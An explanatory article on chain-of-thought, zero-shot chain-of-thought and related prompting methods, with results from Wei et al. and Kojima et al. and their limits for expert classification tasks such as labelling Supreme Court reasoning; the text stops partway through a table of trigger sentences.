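# Chain-of-thought, zero-shot chain-of-thought and plan-and-solve prompting, and their limits on complex classification

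## Prompts, labels and fine-tuning: the terms of the comparison

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a large language model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. In the original form, few-shot chain-of-thought (few-shot CoT), the user puts a few examples with worked solutions before the question. Zero-shot CoT replaces the examples with a sentence such as "Let's think step by step". Plan-and-solve prompting asks the model to make a plan and then carry it out. Researchers published all three in 2022 and 2023 and tested them mostly on arithmetic, commonsense questions and small symbolic puzzles, where accuracy often rose by a wide margin.

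Many people want to use language models to label thousands of documents, such as court opinions, medical notes or political speeches. Paying experts to read them all is slow and expensive, while a prompt takes an afternoon to write, so a prompt that could do the experts' work would be very useful. But a method that helps with arithmetic may not help a model classify documents.

### How a language model writes

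A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for each token that might come next, using a large network of numbers, called weights or parameters, that were set during training. To write, the model picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the end of the text and computes the probabilities again for the longer text, repeating this until it picks a token that marks the end of the reply. The prompt is the text that a user supplies at the start. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, reduce both question answering and instruction following to this loop.

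The same loop can produce a label. Given the prompt 'The sentiment of the sentence "I like Jackie Chan" is', Jurafsky and Martin compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token and take the more likely one as the label. This is direct answering, in which the model gives its answer without writing any steps first. For a prompt x, direct answering picks the label y with the highest P(y | x).

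A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps, s, that the model writes in words before its final answer. The label y then depends on both the prompt x and the steps, P(y | x, s), so a bad step can make the label wrong just as a good one can correct it. Answer extraction, the task of getting the label out of the surrounding text, also requires a parsing rule or a second prompt.

A model generates its output in order, so if it gives its label before its reasons, the label still comes from P(y | x) and the reasons can't change it. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which introduced few-shot CoT, tested the effect of order on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. Google's LaMDA model, with 137 billion parameters, solved 6.5% of the problems by direct answering, 14.3% when the examples in its prompt put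 the steps before the answer, and 6.1% when they put the steps after it.

A prompt meant to elicit chain-of-thought can easily end up asking for a direct answer. In *Modeling Legal Reasoning*, Thalken, Stiglitz and colleagues (2023) wanted GPT-4 and two other models to reason their way to a label. Their prompt includes the phrase "Let's analyze the following passage step-by-step", but then asks for the label as the first word of the reply, followed by the explanation. A model that follows these instructions exactly is answering directly, because it gives the label before writing any reasoning.

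Written steps also add no outside information, because they come from the same weights and prompt as a direct answer. But later tokens can build on an intermediate result once it is written down, which helps greatly when the problem has intermediate results.

### Prompts and training

A zero-shot prompt contains an instruction but no solved examples, while a few-shot prompt adds some. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, few-shot meant as many examples as would fit into the model's context window of 2,048 tokens, typically 10 to 100. Neither kind of prompt changes the model's weights, so the model retains nothing from the examples after the conversation ends. Jurafsky and Martin think that the examples mainly convey the task and the output format, since examples with wrong answers can still improve results. If so, ten well-chosen passages may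 not teach a model much about a difficult distinction. Edwards and Camacho-Collados note in *Language Models for Text Classification* (2024) that slight changes to a prompt's wording can make a large difference to the results.

Fine-tuning changes an existing model's weights by training it further on labelled examples of the task, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands of them according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. Every new task then needs a new dataset. The model may also come to rely on accidental features of its training texts and do badly on other kinds of text.

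For labelling, researchers often fine-tune an encoder. An encoder turns each token of a text into a list of numbers, using the words on both sides of it, and does not generate text. The best known is BERT. *BERT* (2018) describes how to fine-tune it for classification by feeding the list of numbers for a special summary token into an added output layer that scores the possible labels, then training the whole network on labelled examples. The result is an encoder classifier. One such model, LEGAL-BERT, discussed later, was trained on legal texts from the start. These models are much smaller than GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. The base version of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, has 125 million.

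An encoder classifier cannot produce a chain of thought at all. So when an experiment sets one against a prompted model, two things differ, the labelled data and the type of model, and it takes some care to say which of them made the difference. (Fine-tuning works on models that write text too, which gives experimenters one way of pulling the two apart.)

The distinction between direct answering and chain of thought has also blurred since 2022. Developers now train some models, called reasoning models, by rewarding correct answers to problems with a clear right answer. These models write a long chain of thought before answering whether or not they are prompted to, so adding "think step by step" to the prompt requests something they already do.

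### What makes a classification task complex

In one GSM8K problem, the task is to work out how much seed Herman needs to feed the birds in December, January and February if he gives them half a cup every morning and half a cup every afternoon. The months have 31, 31 and 28 days, which makes 90 (ignoring leap years). Two half cups a day make one cup a day. Ninety days at one cup a day take 90 cups. Each step is either right or wrong, anyone can check it, and the last step depends on the first two. A program can mark the final number.

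Thalken and colleagues' task is to classify the reasoning in paragraphs from US Supreme Court opinions that interpret statutes as "formal", "grand" or, if it is neither, "none". The first two terms come from the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn. A judge reasoning formally applies rules and treats the law as a closed system. A judge reasoning in the grand style treats the law as unfinished and considers whether a decision makes sense in its political, social and economic setting. The task can be broken into two steps, deciding first whether the paragraph interprets a statute and then whether it reasons from rules or from consequences. But the second step repeats the original question, and only another expert's judgement can check the answer.

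Thalken and colleagues attribute the difficulty to having to understand an abstract principle and then decide whether a specialised example falls under it. Guessing someone's party from a tweet is easier for a model because its training data associate certain words with certain parties. Complex classification, then, means assigning texts to categories that take specialist knowledge or contested judgement to apply. The number of categories matters little. Thalken and colleagues' task has only three, but upper-year students at a highly selective law school needed weeks of practice, and a codebook (the written definitions, examples and decision rules for annotators) that they kept revising, before they applied the categories consistently.

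Tasks like this tend to have too little data for the classes that most need it. The team oversampled paragraphs containing telltale terms such as "dictionary" or "legislative history", yet only 329 of roughly 2,750 paragraphs were labelled formal, against 551 grand and 1,869 none. More labels are hard to get because, as Edwards and Camacho-Collados observe, few people are qualified to label texts in law and medicine.

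The experts also disagree with one another. Their agreement is usually measured with Krippendorff's alpha, 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if the same labels were assigned to the texts at random. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The correction for chance matters when one class dominates. If 68% of labels are "none", 20% "grand" and 12% "formal", two labels drawn at random match 0.68² + 0.20² + 0.12² = 52% of the time, so a raw agreement of 60% would be a poor result.

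The four law students reached an alpha of 0.63. Given those label shares, they disagreed on about 18 in 100 pairs of labels, compared with 48 expected by chance. This is respectable agreement for a hard task, but it complicates grading a model because the answer key is itself partly a matter of judgement. The team settled 101 low-confidence paragraphs by discussion and majority vote. When a model's label for one of these differs from the key, the model may be wrong, or it may have chosen the label that lost the vote.

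### Precision, recall and macro F1

Accuracy, the share of texts given the right label, suits word problems but is a bad score when the classes are unbalanced. If 100 passages have the proportions above (68 none, 20 grand, 12 formal), a classifier that always answers "none" is 68% accurate, yet it does not find any of the grand or formal passages the researchers were looking for.

Precision and recall expose this. For a given class, precision is the share of the classifier's picks that are correct, and recall is the share of the class's true members that the classifier found. F1 combines them:

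F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This is the harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a classifier cannot buy a good F1 with high recall alone. Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores of all classes. Each class has equal weight however rare it is, which is why researchers with uneven classes often choose it, as in *Are Prompts All You Need?* (2025), a study of classifying software requirements. (Micro F1, which also turns up in papers, pools all the decisions first, so the largest class dominates it. Where each text has exactly one label, it equals accuracy.)

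A classifier that always answers "none" has a precision of 68/100 and a recall of 68/68 on that class, so its F1 is 2 × 0.68 × 1 / 1.68, or 0.81. It never predicts "grand" or "formal", so its F1 on each is 0. Its macro F1 is (0.81 + 0 + 0)/3, about 0.27.

A second, invented classifier labels 58 passages "none", 25 "grand" and 17 "formal". It correctly labels 50 of the 68 none passages, 12 of the 20 grand and 6 of the 12 formal, so its accuracy is also 68%.

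| Class | Passages | Always "none": F1 | Second classifier: precision | Second classifier: recall | Second classifier: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Grand | 20 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Formal | 12 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Macro F1 | | 0.27 | | | 0.58 |

The accuracies are identical, but the macro F1 scores are 0.27 and 0.58. On data with this split, a classifier can reach 0.27 by giving every text the same label, so a model that scores below 0.27 does worse than one that ignores the text.

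Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found that researchers use the name "macro F1" for two different formulas. One is the average of F1 scores just described. The other averages precision and recall separately over the classes, then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. The formulas give nearly the same score for the second classifier in the table (0.58 and 0.59), but Opitz and Burst show that the gap can be as large as 0.5 when a classifier's errors are skewed enough. Scores from papers that used different formulas are therefore not comparable.

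The test sets are also small. Thalken and colleagues tested on a quarter of their paragraphs at a time, which leaves about 82 formal ones in each test. A single paragraph therefore moves recall for that class by more than a percentage point. With so few examples, a difference of a point or two in macro F1 between two prompts may well be noise.

Experiments on these methods address what writing out steps adds over direct answering, with the same model and texts, and what labelled examples add over even the best prompt. Writing out steps could lift a prompted model well above direct answering and still leave it far below a small classifier trained on two thousand labelled paragraphs.

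## Chain-of-thought prompting with worked examples

Before 2022, researchers who wanted a language model to write out its reasoning usually trained it on thousands of worked solutions, which took much more effort to write than bare answers. Few-shot prompting took far less effort, but it did badly on problems with several steps, and large models often did little better than small ones. Wei and colleagues at Google combined the two approaches by putting worked solutions in the examples of a few-shot prompt.

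### The prompt format

An ordinary few-shot prompt consists of example inputs paired with their outputs. Few-shot CoT adds written steps between each input and its output. In the paper's opening example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each. The ordinary prompt gives only the answer, 11. The chain-of-thought prompt includes the steps before the answer, stating that 2 cans of 3 balls make 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11.

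Both prompts end with the same new question, about a cafeteria that had 23 apples, used 20 for lunch and bought 6 more. With the ordinary prompt, the model answered 27. With the worked example, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

The worked examples can lead the model to reason without an explicit instruction, because a language model tends to continue the pattern in its prompt, and the pattern here is question, steps, answer. Every example also ends with "The answer is" followed by the result, which makes it easy to extract.

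### What the team tested

Wei and colleagues wrote eight easy examples by hand and did not tune them. In one, a server room starts with nine computers and gains five more each day from Monday to Thursday. They used these eight for four of the five arithmetic benchmarks. The fifth, AQuA, is multiple choice, so they used four different examples for it. For direct answering, they used ordinary few-shot prompts without the reasoning steps.

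They tested the prompts, without fine-tuning any model, on OpenAI's GPT-3 and Codex (a model trained on code) and on LaMDA, PaLM and UL2. GPT-3, LaMDA and PaLM came in several sizes, up to 540 billion parameters for PaLM. The tests covered arithmetic, commonsense questions and two symbolic puzzles.

The table gives the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 and the largest PaLM on some of these tests, in per cent.

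| Test | GPT-3, direct | GPT-3, few-shot CoT | PaLM, direct | PaLM, few-shot CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (multi-step word problems) | 15.6 | 46.9 | 17.9 | 56.9 |
| MultiArith (multi-step word problems) | 33.8 | 91.7 | 42.2 | 94.7 |
| SingleOp (one-step word problems) | 90.9 | 88.8 | 94.1 | 94.1 |
| CSQA (multiple-choice commonsense) | 79.5 | 73.5 | 78.1 | 79.9 |
| StrategyQA (yes/no, several facts) | 65.9 | 65.4 | 68.6 | 77.8 |
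| Date Understanding | 43.8 | 52.1 | 49.0 | 65.3 |
| Sports Understanding (plausible or not) | 69.6 | 82.4 | 80.5 | 95.4 |

On GSM8K, PaLM went from solving about 236 of the 1,319 test problems (18%) to about 750 (57%). Codex did better, rising from 19.7% to 63.1%. These are large gains for a change of prompt, even though GSM8K problems take two to eight steps, often more than the one or two in the hand-written examples.

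Gains were even larger on the symbolic puzzles. In one, the model joins the last letters of the words in a name, so that "Amy Brown" becomes "yn". LaMDA's accuracy rose from 5.8% to 77.5%, and PaLM's to almost 100%. PaLM also solved 63% of four-word names after seeing examples with only two words, while direct answering failed on these longer names. Wei and colleagues call these toy tasks because the examples contain the whole procedure and the model only has to repeat it with new letters.

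### Where written steps did not help

Few-shot CoT mostly made small models worse. On GSM8K, it lowered the score of the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 from 4.0% to 2.4% and that of the 8-billion-parameter LaMDA from 3.2% to 1.6%. These models wrote fluent but illogical steps and often never reached an answer that a program could extract. Wei and colleagues concluded that the method needs a model of roughly 100 billion parameters, though it tripled the score of the 62-billion-parameter PaLM, from 9.6% to 29.9%.

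"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" examines 45 wrong answers from the 62-billion-parameter PaLM to see how model size helps. It attributes 20 to misunderstanding the problem and 18 to a missing step. One problem asks how many 6-inch pieces can be cut from a wire 4 feet long. The smaller PaLM multiplied 4 by 6 and got 24, while the largest converted the length to 48 inches, divided by 6 and got 8. The largest PaLM fixed a substantial share of both kinds of error.

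Chain-of-thought prompting didn't help on easy problems either. SingleOp and MultiArith are both from the MAWPS benchmark and differ mainly in how many operations a problem takes. GPT-3 gained 58 points on MultiArith but lost 2 on SingleOp, where it already solved 91% of the problems and a one-step problem has no intermediate result to write down. A later review of more than a hundred papers attributed most of the gain from chain of thought to symbolic calculation of the kind MultiArith requires.

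The commonsense results are more mixed and more relevant to classification. Sports Understanding, for example, is a two-label classification task in which the model decides whether a sentence is plausible. In one worked example, the sentence is about João Moutinho catching a screen pass. The explanation is that Moutinho is a soccer player and the screen pass is part of American football, so the sentence is implausible. With such examples, PaLM reached 95.4% accuracy, compared with 84% for an unaided sports enthusiast.

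On CSQA, by contrast, GPT-3 lost 6 points and Codex more than 4, while PaLM gained less than 2. Wei and colleagues say only that the gains did not transfer perfectly between models, but their examples suggest a possible reason. One question asks what people use to absorb extra ink from a fountain pen. The first step is that the answer must be something that absorbs ink, and the second is that only a blotter does. The first restates the question and the second gives the answer, so neither helps the model find it. The steps in the sports examples split a question into two facts that the model can recall separately and then compare.

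That difference probably matters more for labelling than whether a task counts as arithmetic or language. If a label follows from two or three simpler facts, the model can write those facts down before choosing the label. There is little reason to expect a gain when the steps only restate the label's definition and assert that the text fits it.

### Three explanations that the ablations test

An ablation removes or changes one part of a method to see whether the gain remains. Wei and colleagues ran three, each to test a simpler explanation of why the prompt works. The results below show accuracy in per cent for LaMDA with 137 billion parameters. They did not run the equation-only prompt on the last two tests.

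| Prompt | GSM8K | MAWPS | Sports | Last letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 6.5 | 43.2 | 59.5 | 5.8 |
| Equation only | 5.4 | 50.1 | – | – |
| Row of dots | 6.4 | 41.3 | 61.6 | 7.2 |
| Steps after the answer | 6.1 | 43.6 | 63.0 | 0.0 |
| Few-shot CoT | 14.3 | 57.9 | 85.8 | 77.5 |

The equation-only version tests whether the model needs only to write down the right equation. Its examples contain an equation and an answer but no sentences. This helped on MAWPS, where an equation follows easily from the question, but not on GSM8K. In one GSM8K problem, Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of a game and 25% more in the second 20. Asked for the equation alone, LaMDA wrote 4 + 20 × 0.25 and got 6. With steps in words, it worked out that Mike scored 5 points in the second period and 9 in total. So the sentences help the model turn a situation into arithmetic, at least when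 the situation is complicated.

Another possibility is that extra tokens help whatever they contain, because the network does more computation before it answers. To test this, the team had the model write a row of dots as long as the equation the problem needed, and then the answer. Accuracy stayed at the level of direct answering, so extra computation does not explain the gain in these models. Some recent large models do benefit from meaningless tokens. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, used them to raise the accuracy of the open-weight model DeepSeek V3 on small systems of equations from 31% to 61%.

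The third explanation is that worked examples only remind the model of relevant knowledge from its training. If so, the steps should help even when the examples put them after the answer. Steps placed there did not help on GSM8K, and results on the other tests were similar. On Sports Understanding, where stored knowledge matters most, steps after the answer gave a gain of 3.5 points, compared with 26 points for steps before it. The model therefore uses the steps it has written to produce the answer.

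Together, these results are good evidence that both the content and the position of the steps matter. They don't show whether the model is reasoning in any deeper sense, and Wei and colleagues also leave that question open.

### How much the examples themselves matter

Small changes to a few-shot prompt can greatly affect accuracy. Wei and colleagues cite an earlier finding that reordering the examples moved GPT-3's accuracy on a sentiment test from 54.3%, close to chance, to 93.4%. To check for this sensitivity in chain-of-thought prompting, they had two more co-authors write steps for the same eight problems. On GSM8K, LaMDA scored between 14.3% and 17.6% with the three co-authors' versions and about 12.6% with solutions written by crowd workers. All of these scores were at least about twice the 6.5% from direct answering.

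The method was less stable on a puzzle that asks whether a coin is still heads up after several people flip it or leave it alone. LaMDA scored 99.6% with one author's steps and 71.4% with another's, while guessing gives 50%. Changing the order of the examples also changed these scores a lot. Wei and colleagues suspect that several examples in a row with the same answer push the model towards that answer. This problem is specific to tasks with a small set of labels, so it would affect classifying court opinions more than solving word problems.

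The skill of the person writing the examples can also matter a lot. Two co-authors failed to write steps that would get a model to reverse a list of five items, but a third wrote steps that let the model do it perfectly.

### Reading the right and wrong answers

Accuracy does not measure the quality of the reasoning steps. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains of thought that had led LaMDA to a wrong answer on GSM8K and sorted them by how much each would have to change to be correct.

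They judged 46% to be nearly right. In 8% of the 50, the only mistake was in the calculation. For example, LaMDA multiplied 3 rose bushes by 25 roses by 8 thorns and got 300 instead of 600. Another 16% used a wrong number in otherwise sound reasoning, and 22% left out one step. In one of these, LaMDA calculated that one recipe has 20 instructions and the other 40, but did not add them.

The other 54% had major errors, nearly all of them misunderstandings of the problem. In one problem, Gretchen has 110 coins, with 30 more gold than silver. LaMDA subtracted 30 from 110 and answered that she had 80 silver coins, which leaves 30 gold ones and contradicts the question. In 8 of the 27 cases with major errors, the steps were also incoherent, meaning that one statement did not follow from another.

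Adding a calculator, which can fix arithmetic errors, raised LaMDA's score from 14.3% to 17.8%, but a calculator cannot fix a misreading like the one in the problem about Gretchen's coins. Labelling a judge's reasoning involves no arithmetic, so errors there are more likely to be misreadings, and a model that has misread a passage may write several confident sentences based on that mistake.

The team also read 50 chains that had led to correct answers and found that all but one or two were sound, with the exceptions reaching the right number by luck. But they warn against expecting this on other tasks. A wrong method will often produce "yes" but rarely a specific number such as 540. In a task with three labels, a model that guesses at random is right a third of the time, and it can write a plausible justification every time. A correct label is therefore weak evidence that the model's explanation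 is correct.

### Could it work for any task?

Wei and colleagues suggest that chain-of-thought prompting may apply, in principle, to "any task that humans can solve via language". A user can ask for steps on any question, but Wei and colleagues are more cautious in their appendix about whether the steps raise accuracy. They expect the largest gains when a task is hard and needs several steps of reasoning, when the model is large, and when direct answering improves little as models grow.

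The paper's own results support the narrower claim. PaLM gained 39 points on GSM8K, where all three conditions hold, and nothing on one-step problems, where the first does not. CSQA is a better test of the broad claim because people clearly answer its questions through language. Two of the three strongest models lost accuracy on it with chain-of-thought prompting.

Labelling Supreme Court paragraphs as formal or grand is also a task that people solve through language. The task is hard and large models are available for it, but it has few real steps. Writing down whether the paragraph interprets a statute might well prevent some errors, but a sentence saying that the judge reasons from consequences resembles the sentence about the blotter.

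None of the 2022 experiments used labels that require specialist training or that trained people disagree about. Wei and colleagues left some tasks, including machine translation, for others to test. The paper gives a reason to try the method on expert labels but no evidence that it works on them.

### The comparison with a fine-tuned model

The result that drew the most attention was that PaLM, with eight examples, beat a fine-tuned GPT-3 on GSM8K. The fine-tuned model came from *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), the OpenAI paper that introduced the benchmark. GPT-3 solved 33% of the test problems after fine-tuning on about 7,500 problems with written solutions, and 55% with a verifier.

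A verifier is a second model that scores solutions. Cobbe and colleagues had the fine-tuned model write 100 solutions to each training problem, and marked each solution right or wrong by its final answer alone. They trained the verifier to predict those marks. At test time the fine-tuned model wrote 100 solutions per problem, and the system returned the one the verifier scored highest.

PaLM's 56.9% is far above 33%, but its lead over 55% is about 25 problems out of 1,319, which could easily be chance. Matching GPT-3's 55% was still impressive, because PaLM used eight examples, wrote only one solution per problem and had no calculator, while GPT-3 had a calculator and 100 attempts at each problem.

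The comparison between PaLM with few-shot chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting and fine-tuned GPT-3 is weaker evidence about fine-tuning than it looks, because PaLM has three times as many parameters. GPT-3 with few-shot CoT is a closer match. It scored 46.9%, better than plain fine-tuning but worse than fine-tuning with a verifier. However, Wei and colleagues used a later version of GPT-3 that had probably had extra training in following instructions. They also did not fine-tune PaLM, so the comparison cannot show how training on 7,500 labelled problems would have affected its score.

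The prompted and fine-tuned models also both wrote out their steps. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 to give only the final answer, its accuracy fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. The fine-tuned model therefore already had the advantage that chain-of-thought prompting provides, and the comparison was between prompting with eight worked solutions and fine-tuning on several thousand.

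Eight worked examples can be enough for word problems because these need arithmetic, ordinary reading and a few facts, such as the number of days in a week. A large model has already learned all of this in training, so the examples mainly have to get it to write out its steps. The label "grand" is harder to apply, and even law students needed weeks of practice. Eight worked examples can convey only a little of what the students learned, while two thousand labelled paragraphs contain a great deal of information about how they applied the label. The GSM8K result is good evidence that a prompt can replace fine-tuning when the model already has the knowledge the task requires, but it provides little evidence about tasks where the labelled examples are the main source of that knowledge.

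### GSM8K and worked examples today

GSM8K is now close to solved. Zhang et al. (2026), in *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?*, measured 94.9% for GPT-4 and 97.4% for GPT-5 on GSM8K problems. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that just under 2% of the problems contain serious errors, so little room for improvement is left. In 2021, using what they called a naive extrapolation, they had estimated that fine-tuning alone would need a model with 10 quadrillion parameters to reach 80%. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, lists GSM8K among the benchmarks where top scores have passed 90% and no longer separate the leading models.

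Memorised test questions probably explain little of this. Leading models show little or no drop in accuracy on GSM1k, a set of 1,000 new problems that match GSM8K in difficulty and length, according to *Excess Separability* (2026).

Worked examples have also lost most of their value for word problems. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested recent open models on GSM8K with step-by-step prompts, with and without the eight examples from 2022. The prompt with no examples did best once a scoring error was corrected. The scoring software had taken the last number in each reply as the answer, which made the examples seem helpful because models without them often put their answer in a marked box that the software missed. In most settings, replacing half the text of the examples with "XXX" made little difference to strong models.

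Examples still helped older models such as Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. But Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, much smaller than the models that wrote illogical steps in 2022, did best without them. The size threshold that Wei and colleagues found therefore reflected how developers trained models at the time. Cheng and colleagues think that newer models have seen so much step-by-step reasoning in training that they no longer need examples of it in the prompt. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) reports results consistent with this for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Simply asking them to think step by step still brought modest gains, much smaller than those from 2022.

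## Zero-shot chain-of-thought: one sentence in place of examples

Within months of few-shot CoT, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) showed that a model could write useful steps without worked examples. The team, from the University of Tokyo and Google, used the sentence "Let's think step by step" in place of the examples, and the accuracy of one OpenAI model on a set of word problems rose from 17.7% to 78.7%. The method is attractive for labelling documents because nobody has to write solved examples and the same sentence can be used for every task.

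### Two calls to the model

Unlike worked examples, a trigger sentence doesn't show the model how to present its final answer, so zero-shot CoT calls the model twice for each question, once for the reasoning steps and once for the answer.

The first prompt follows the template "Q: [X]. A: [T]", where [X] is the question and [T] is the trigger sentence that begins the answer. The model continues from there. The second prompt consists of the first prompt, the steps the model wrote, and an answer-extraction sentence suited to the type of answer.

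One of the team's multiple-choice questions asks for the capacity of a tank measuring 8 m × 6 m × 2.5 m. The options are (A) 120 litres, (B) 1,200 litres, (C) 12,000 litres, (D) 120,000 litres and (E) none of these.

1. The first prompt contains the question and its options, followed by "Let's think step by step." The model multiplied the three lengths to get 120 cubic metres, wrote that a cubic metre holds 1,000 litres, and reached 120,000 litres.
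2. The second prompt contains all of that text, followed by "Therefore, among A through E, the answer is". The model completed the sentence with D.
3. A program searched the completion for the first capital letter from A to E and recorded D, which is correct.

For arithmetic, the program takes the first number, so "probably 375 and 376" counts as 375. For yes/no questions, it takes the first "yes" or "no". Direct answering works the same way but with only one call, in which the model completes an answer that begins with a phrase such as "The answer (arabic numerals) is".

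### What the sentence gained and what examples still add

Kojima and colleagues ran most of their tests on text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. The table shows its accuracy in per cent on two sets of word problems.

| Prompt | GSM8K | MultiArith |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answering, no examples | 10.4 | 17.7 |
| Direct answering, 8 examples | 15.6 | 33.8 |
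| Zero-shot CoT | 40.7 | 78.7 |
| Few-shot CoT, 2 examples | 41.3 | 84.8 |
| Few-shot CoT, 8 examples | 48.7 | 93.0 |

On MultiArith's 600 questions, the sentence raised the number of correct answers from 106 to 472. It also did far better than eight examples without steps, so most of the gain came from getting the model to write steps. Eight worked examples did better than the sentence alone, bringing the MultiArith total to 558 and adding 8 points on GSM8K, though two examples added almost nothing on GSM8K.

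Worked examples may also help the model stop once it has the answer. With zero-shot CoT, the model sometimes reached the right answer and then kept calculating. In one problem, a group of 15 people includes 8 children who eat free, and adult meals cost $5. The model worked out that the 7 adults would pay $35, then added the 8 children and answered $43. With worked examples, it stopped at $35.

The sentence did little for small models, and Wei and colleagues had found the same with worked examples. The model's training also mattered. With the sentence, the largest original GPT-3 model rose only from 3.3% to 19.0% on MultiArith, while text-davinci-002 reached 78.7%.

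Adding the sentence raised the largest PaLM model's accuracy on GSM8K from 12.5% to 43.0%. The model solved 35.3% of the problems only with the sentence, but it solved another 4.8% only without it. On some of that 4.8%, the model wrote only blank lines when given the sentence.

### How much depends on the baseline

A badly measured baseline can create an apparent gain. To check for this, Kojima and colleagues reran their tests with a plainer extraction sentence. They replaced wording such as "The answer (Yes or No) is" with "The answer is" for every task, adding "Therefore" in front for zero-shot CoT.

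| Test | Direct, tailored wording | Direct, plain wording | Zero-shot CoT, tailored wording | Zero-shot CoT, plain wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 17.7 | 22.7 | 78.7 | 79.3 |
| GSM8K | 10.4 | 12.5 | 40.7 | 40.5 |
| Coin Flip (yes/no) | 12.8 | 53.8 | 91.4 | 87.8 |
| StrategyQA (yes/no) | 12.7 | 54.3 | 54.8 | 52.3 |
| CommonsenseQA (five options) | 68.8 | 72.6 | 64.6 | 64.0 |

The gain on MultiArith hardly depends on the wording, at 61 points with the tailored phrase and 57 with the plain one. Switching to the plain phrase cuts the gain on Coin Flip from 79 points to 34, which is still large, and turns a gain of 42 points on StrategyQA into a loss of 2.

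Random guessing would get about half of a balanced set of yes/no questions right, so lack of knowledge can't explain a score of 12.7%. The most likely explanation is that the model often completed the tailored phrase with something other than "yes" or "no", and the program marked it wrong. Kojima and colleagues did not treat the 42-point difference as real, and reported that zero-shot CoT brought no gain on commonsense questions.

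Newer models create the opposite problem, because they often write out steps even when asked only for the answer. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, told 29 open-weight models to give only the final answer, with no working. On GSM8K, 43% of the replies ran past 16 tokens, and 63% of a sample of these long replies contained a reasoning step. Such a baseline already includes part of the benefit of chain of thought, so comparing against it understates the gain.

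To keep the model from reasoning before it answered, the team wrote the opening of the answer into its reply and cut the reply off after 16 more tokens. On competition mathematics, chain of thought improved the score of Qwen4-Max, a commercial model run with its reasoning mode off, by 2.7 points over the answers it gave when asked to answer directly, and by 16.0 points over the forced answers. In 16 of the 20 published comparisons the team examined, nothing had stopped the model from reasoning in the baseline.

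When comparing prompts on a labelling task, it therefore helps to read the raw replies before the scores. If the program can't parse the replies to the direct prompt, that prompt scores too low and written steps look better than they are. If the model answers the direct prompt with a paragraph of analysis, it is already writing out steps, so asking for them seems to add nothing.

### Failures when the model must choose one option

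CommonsenseQA (CSQA above) is the closest of these tests to labelling, since the model has to pick one of five options. Adding the step-by-step sentence lowered text-davinci-002's accuracy from 68.8% to 64.6%, or about 50 fewer correct answers on the 1,221 questions. With the plain extraction sentence, the drop was twice as large.

Sometimes writing out the steps led the model to a wrong answer on a question it would otherwise have got right. One question asks where a well-used toy car is likely to be, with "child's room" and "house" among the options. The model correctly chose "child's room" when it answered directly. With the trigger sentence, it wrote that the car would be in a child's room, that a child's room is in a house, and that the car would therefore be in a house. Every step is true, but the model ended up answering a looser question than the one asked.

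Another question was where to play a piano in your neighbourhood if you don't own one. The model correctly chose a neighbour's house when it answered directly, but when it wrote out its steps, it rejected that option as a lot to ask and chose a music store.

In other cases, the model did not choose a single option. When asked where a man watching nesting birds through binoculars might be, it ended with "(A) or (D)", sky or countryside, but the correct answer was forest. When asked what is necessary for getting in shape, it answered "B, C, and D". The program took the first letter, B for exercise, and marked the answer correct.

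Kojima and colleagues read the reasoning behind 50 correct CommonsenseQA answers and judged it faulty in 11, mainly because the model had named several options and the first happened to be right. In the same check on MultiArith, they found faulty reasoning behind only 3 of 50 correct answers. If the CommonsenseQA sample is typical, the model reached the right option by sound reasoning on about half of all CommonsenseQA questions, compared with its score of 64.6%.

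Arithmetic steps tend to narrow the possibilities to one number, but reasoning about which category fits can easily produce a reason for each. A model that reads a Supreme Court paragraph might write that the judge applies a rule and also weighs the consequences, and then conclude "formal or grand". A program that takes the first label it finds would record "formal". If the model usually lists labels in the order the prompt gives them, the program will give the first label to passages that belong under others, and the error won't be visible in the final spreadsheet.

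Human annotators also get borderline passages, but a codebook can give them a tie-breaking rule, and "Let's think step by step" contains no such rule. Counting the replies that name more than one label and handling them separately is a sensible precaution.

Most researchers now ask for the steps and a marked final answer in one prompt instead of making a second call to get the answer. Cheng and colleagues, for example, told models to put the answer in a box. The rule for extracting the answer still matters. *ReasonLab* (Preet, Lin and Patel, 2026) compared eight prompting methods on multiple-choice questions and asked for every answer in a fixed format. One method has the model write and solve practice questions first, so its replies contain several answers in that format. Reading the first answer instead of the last changed that method's accuracy by more than 30 points and the other methods'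 accuracy by at most 0.2 points.

### Sixteen trigger sentences

Kojima and colleagues also tried 16 triggers on MultiArith with text-davinci-002. Nine encouraged reasoning, four were misleading and three were irrelevant. The table shows some of them.

| Trigger | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Let's think step by step. | 78.7 |
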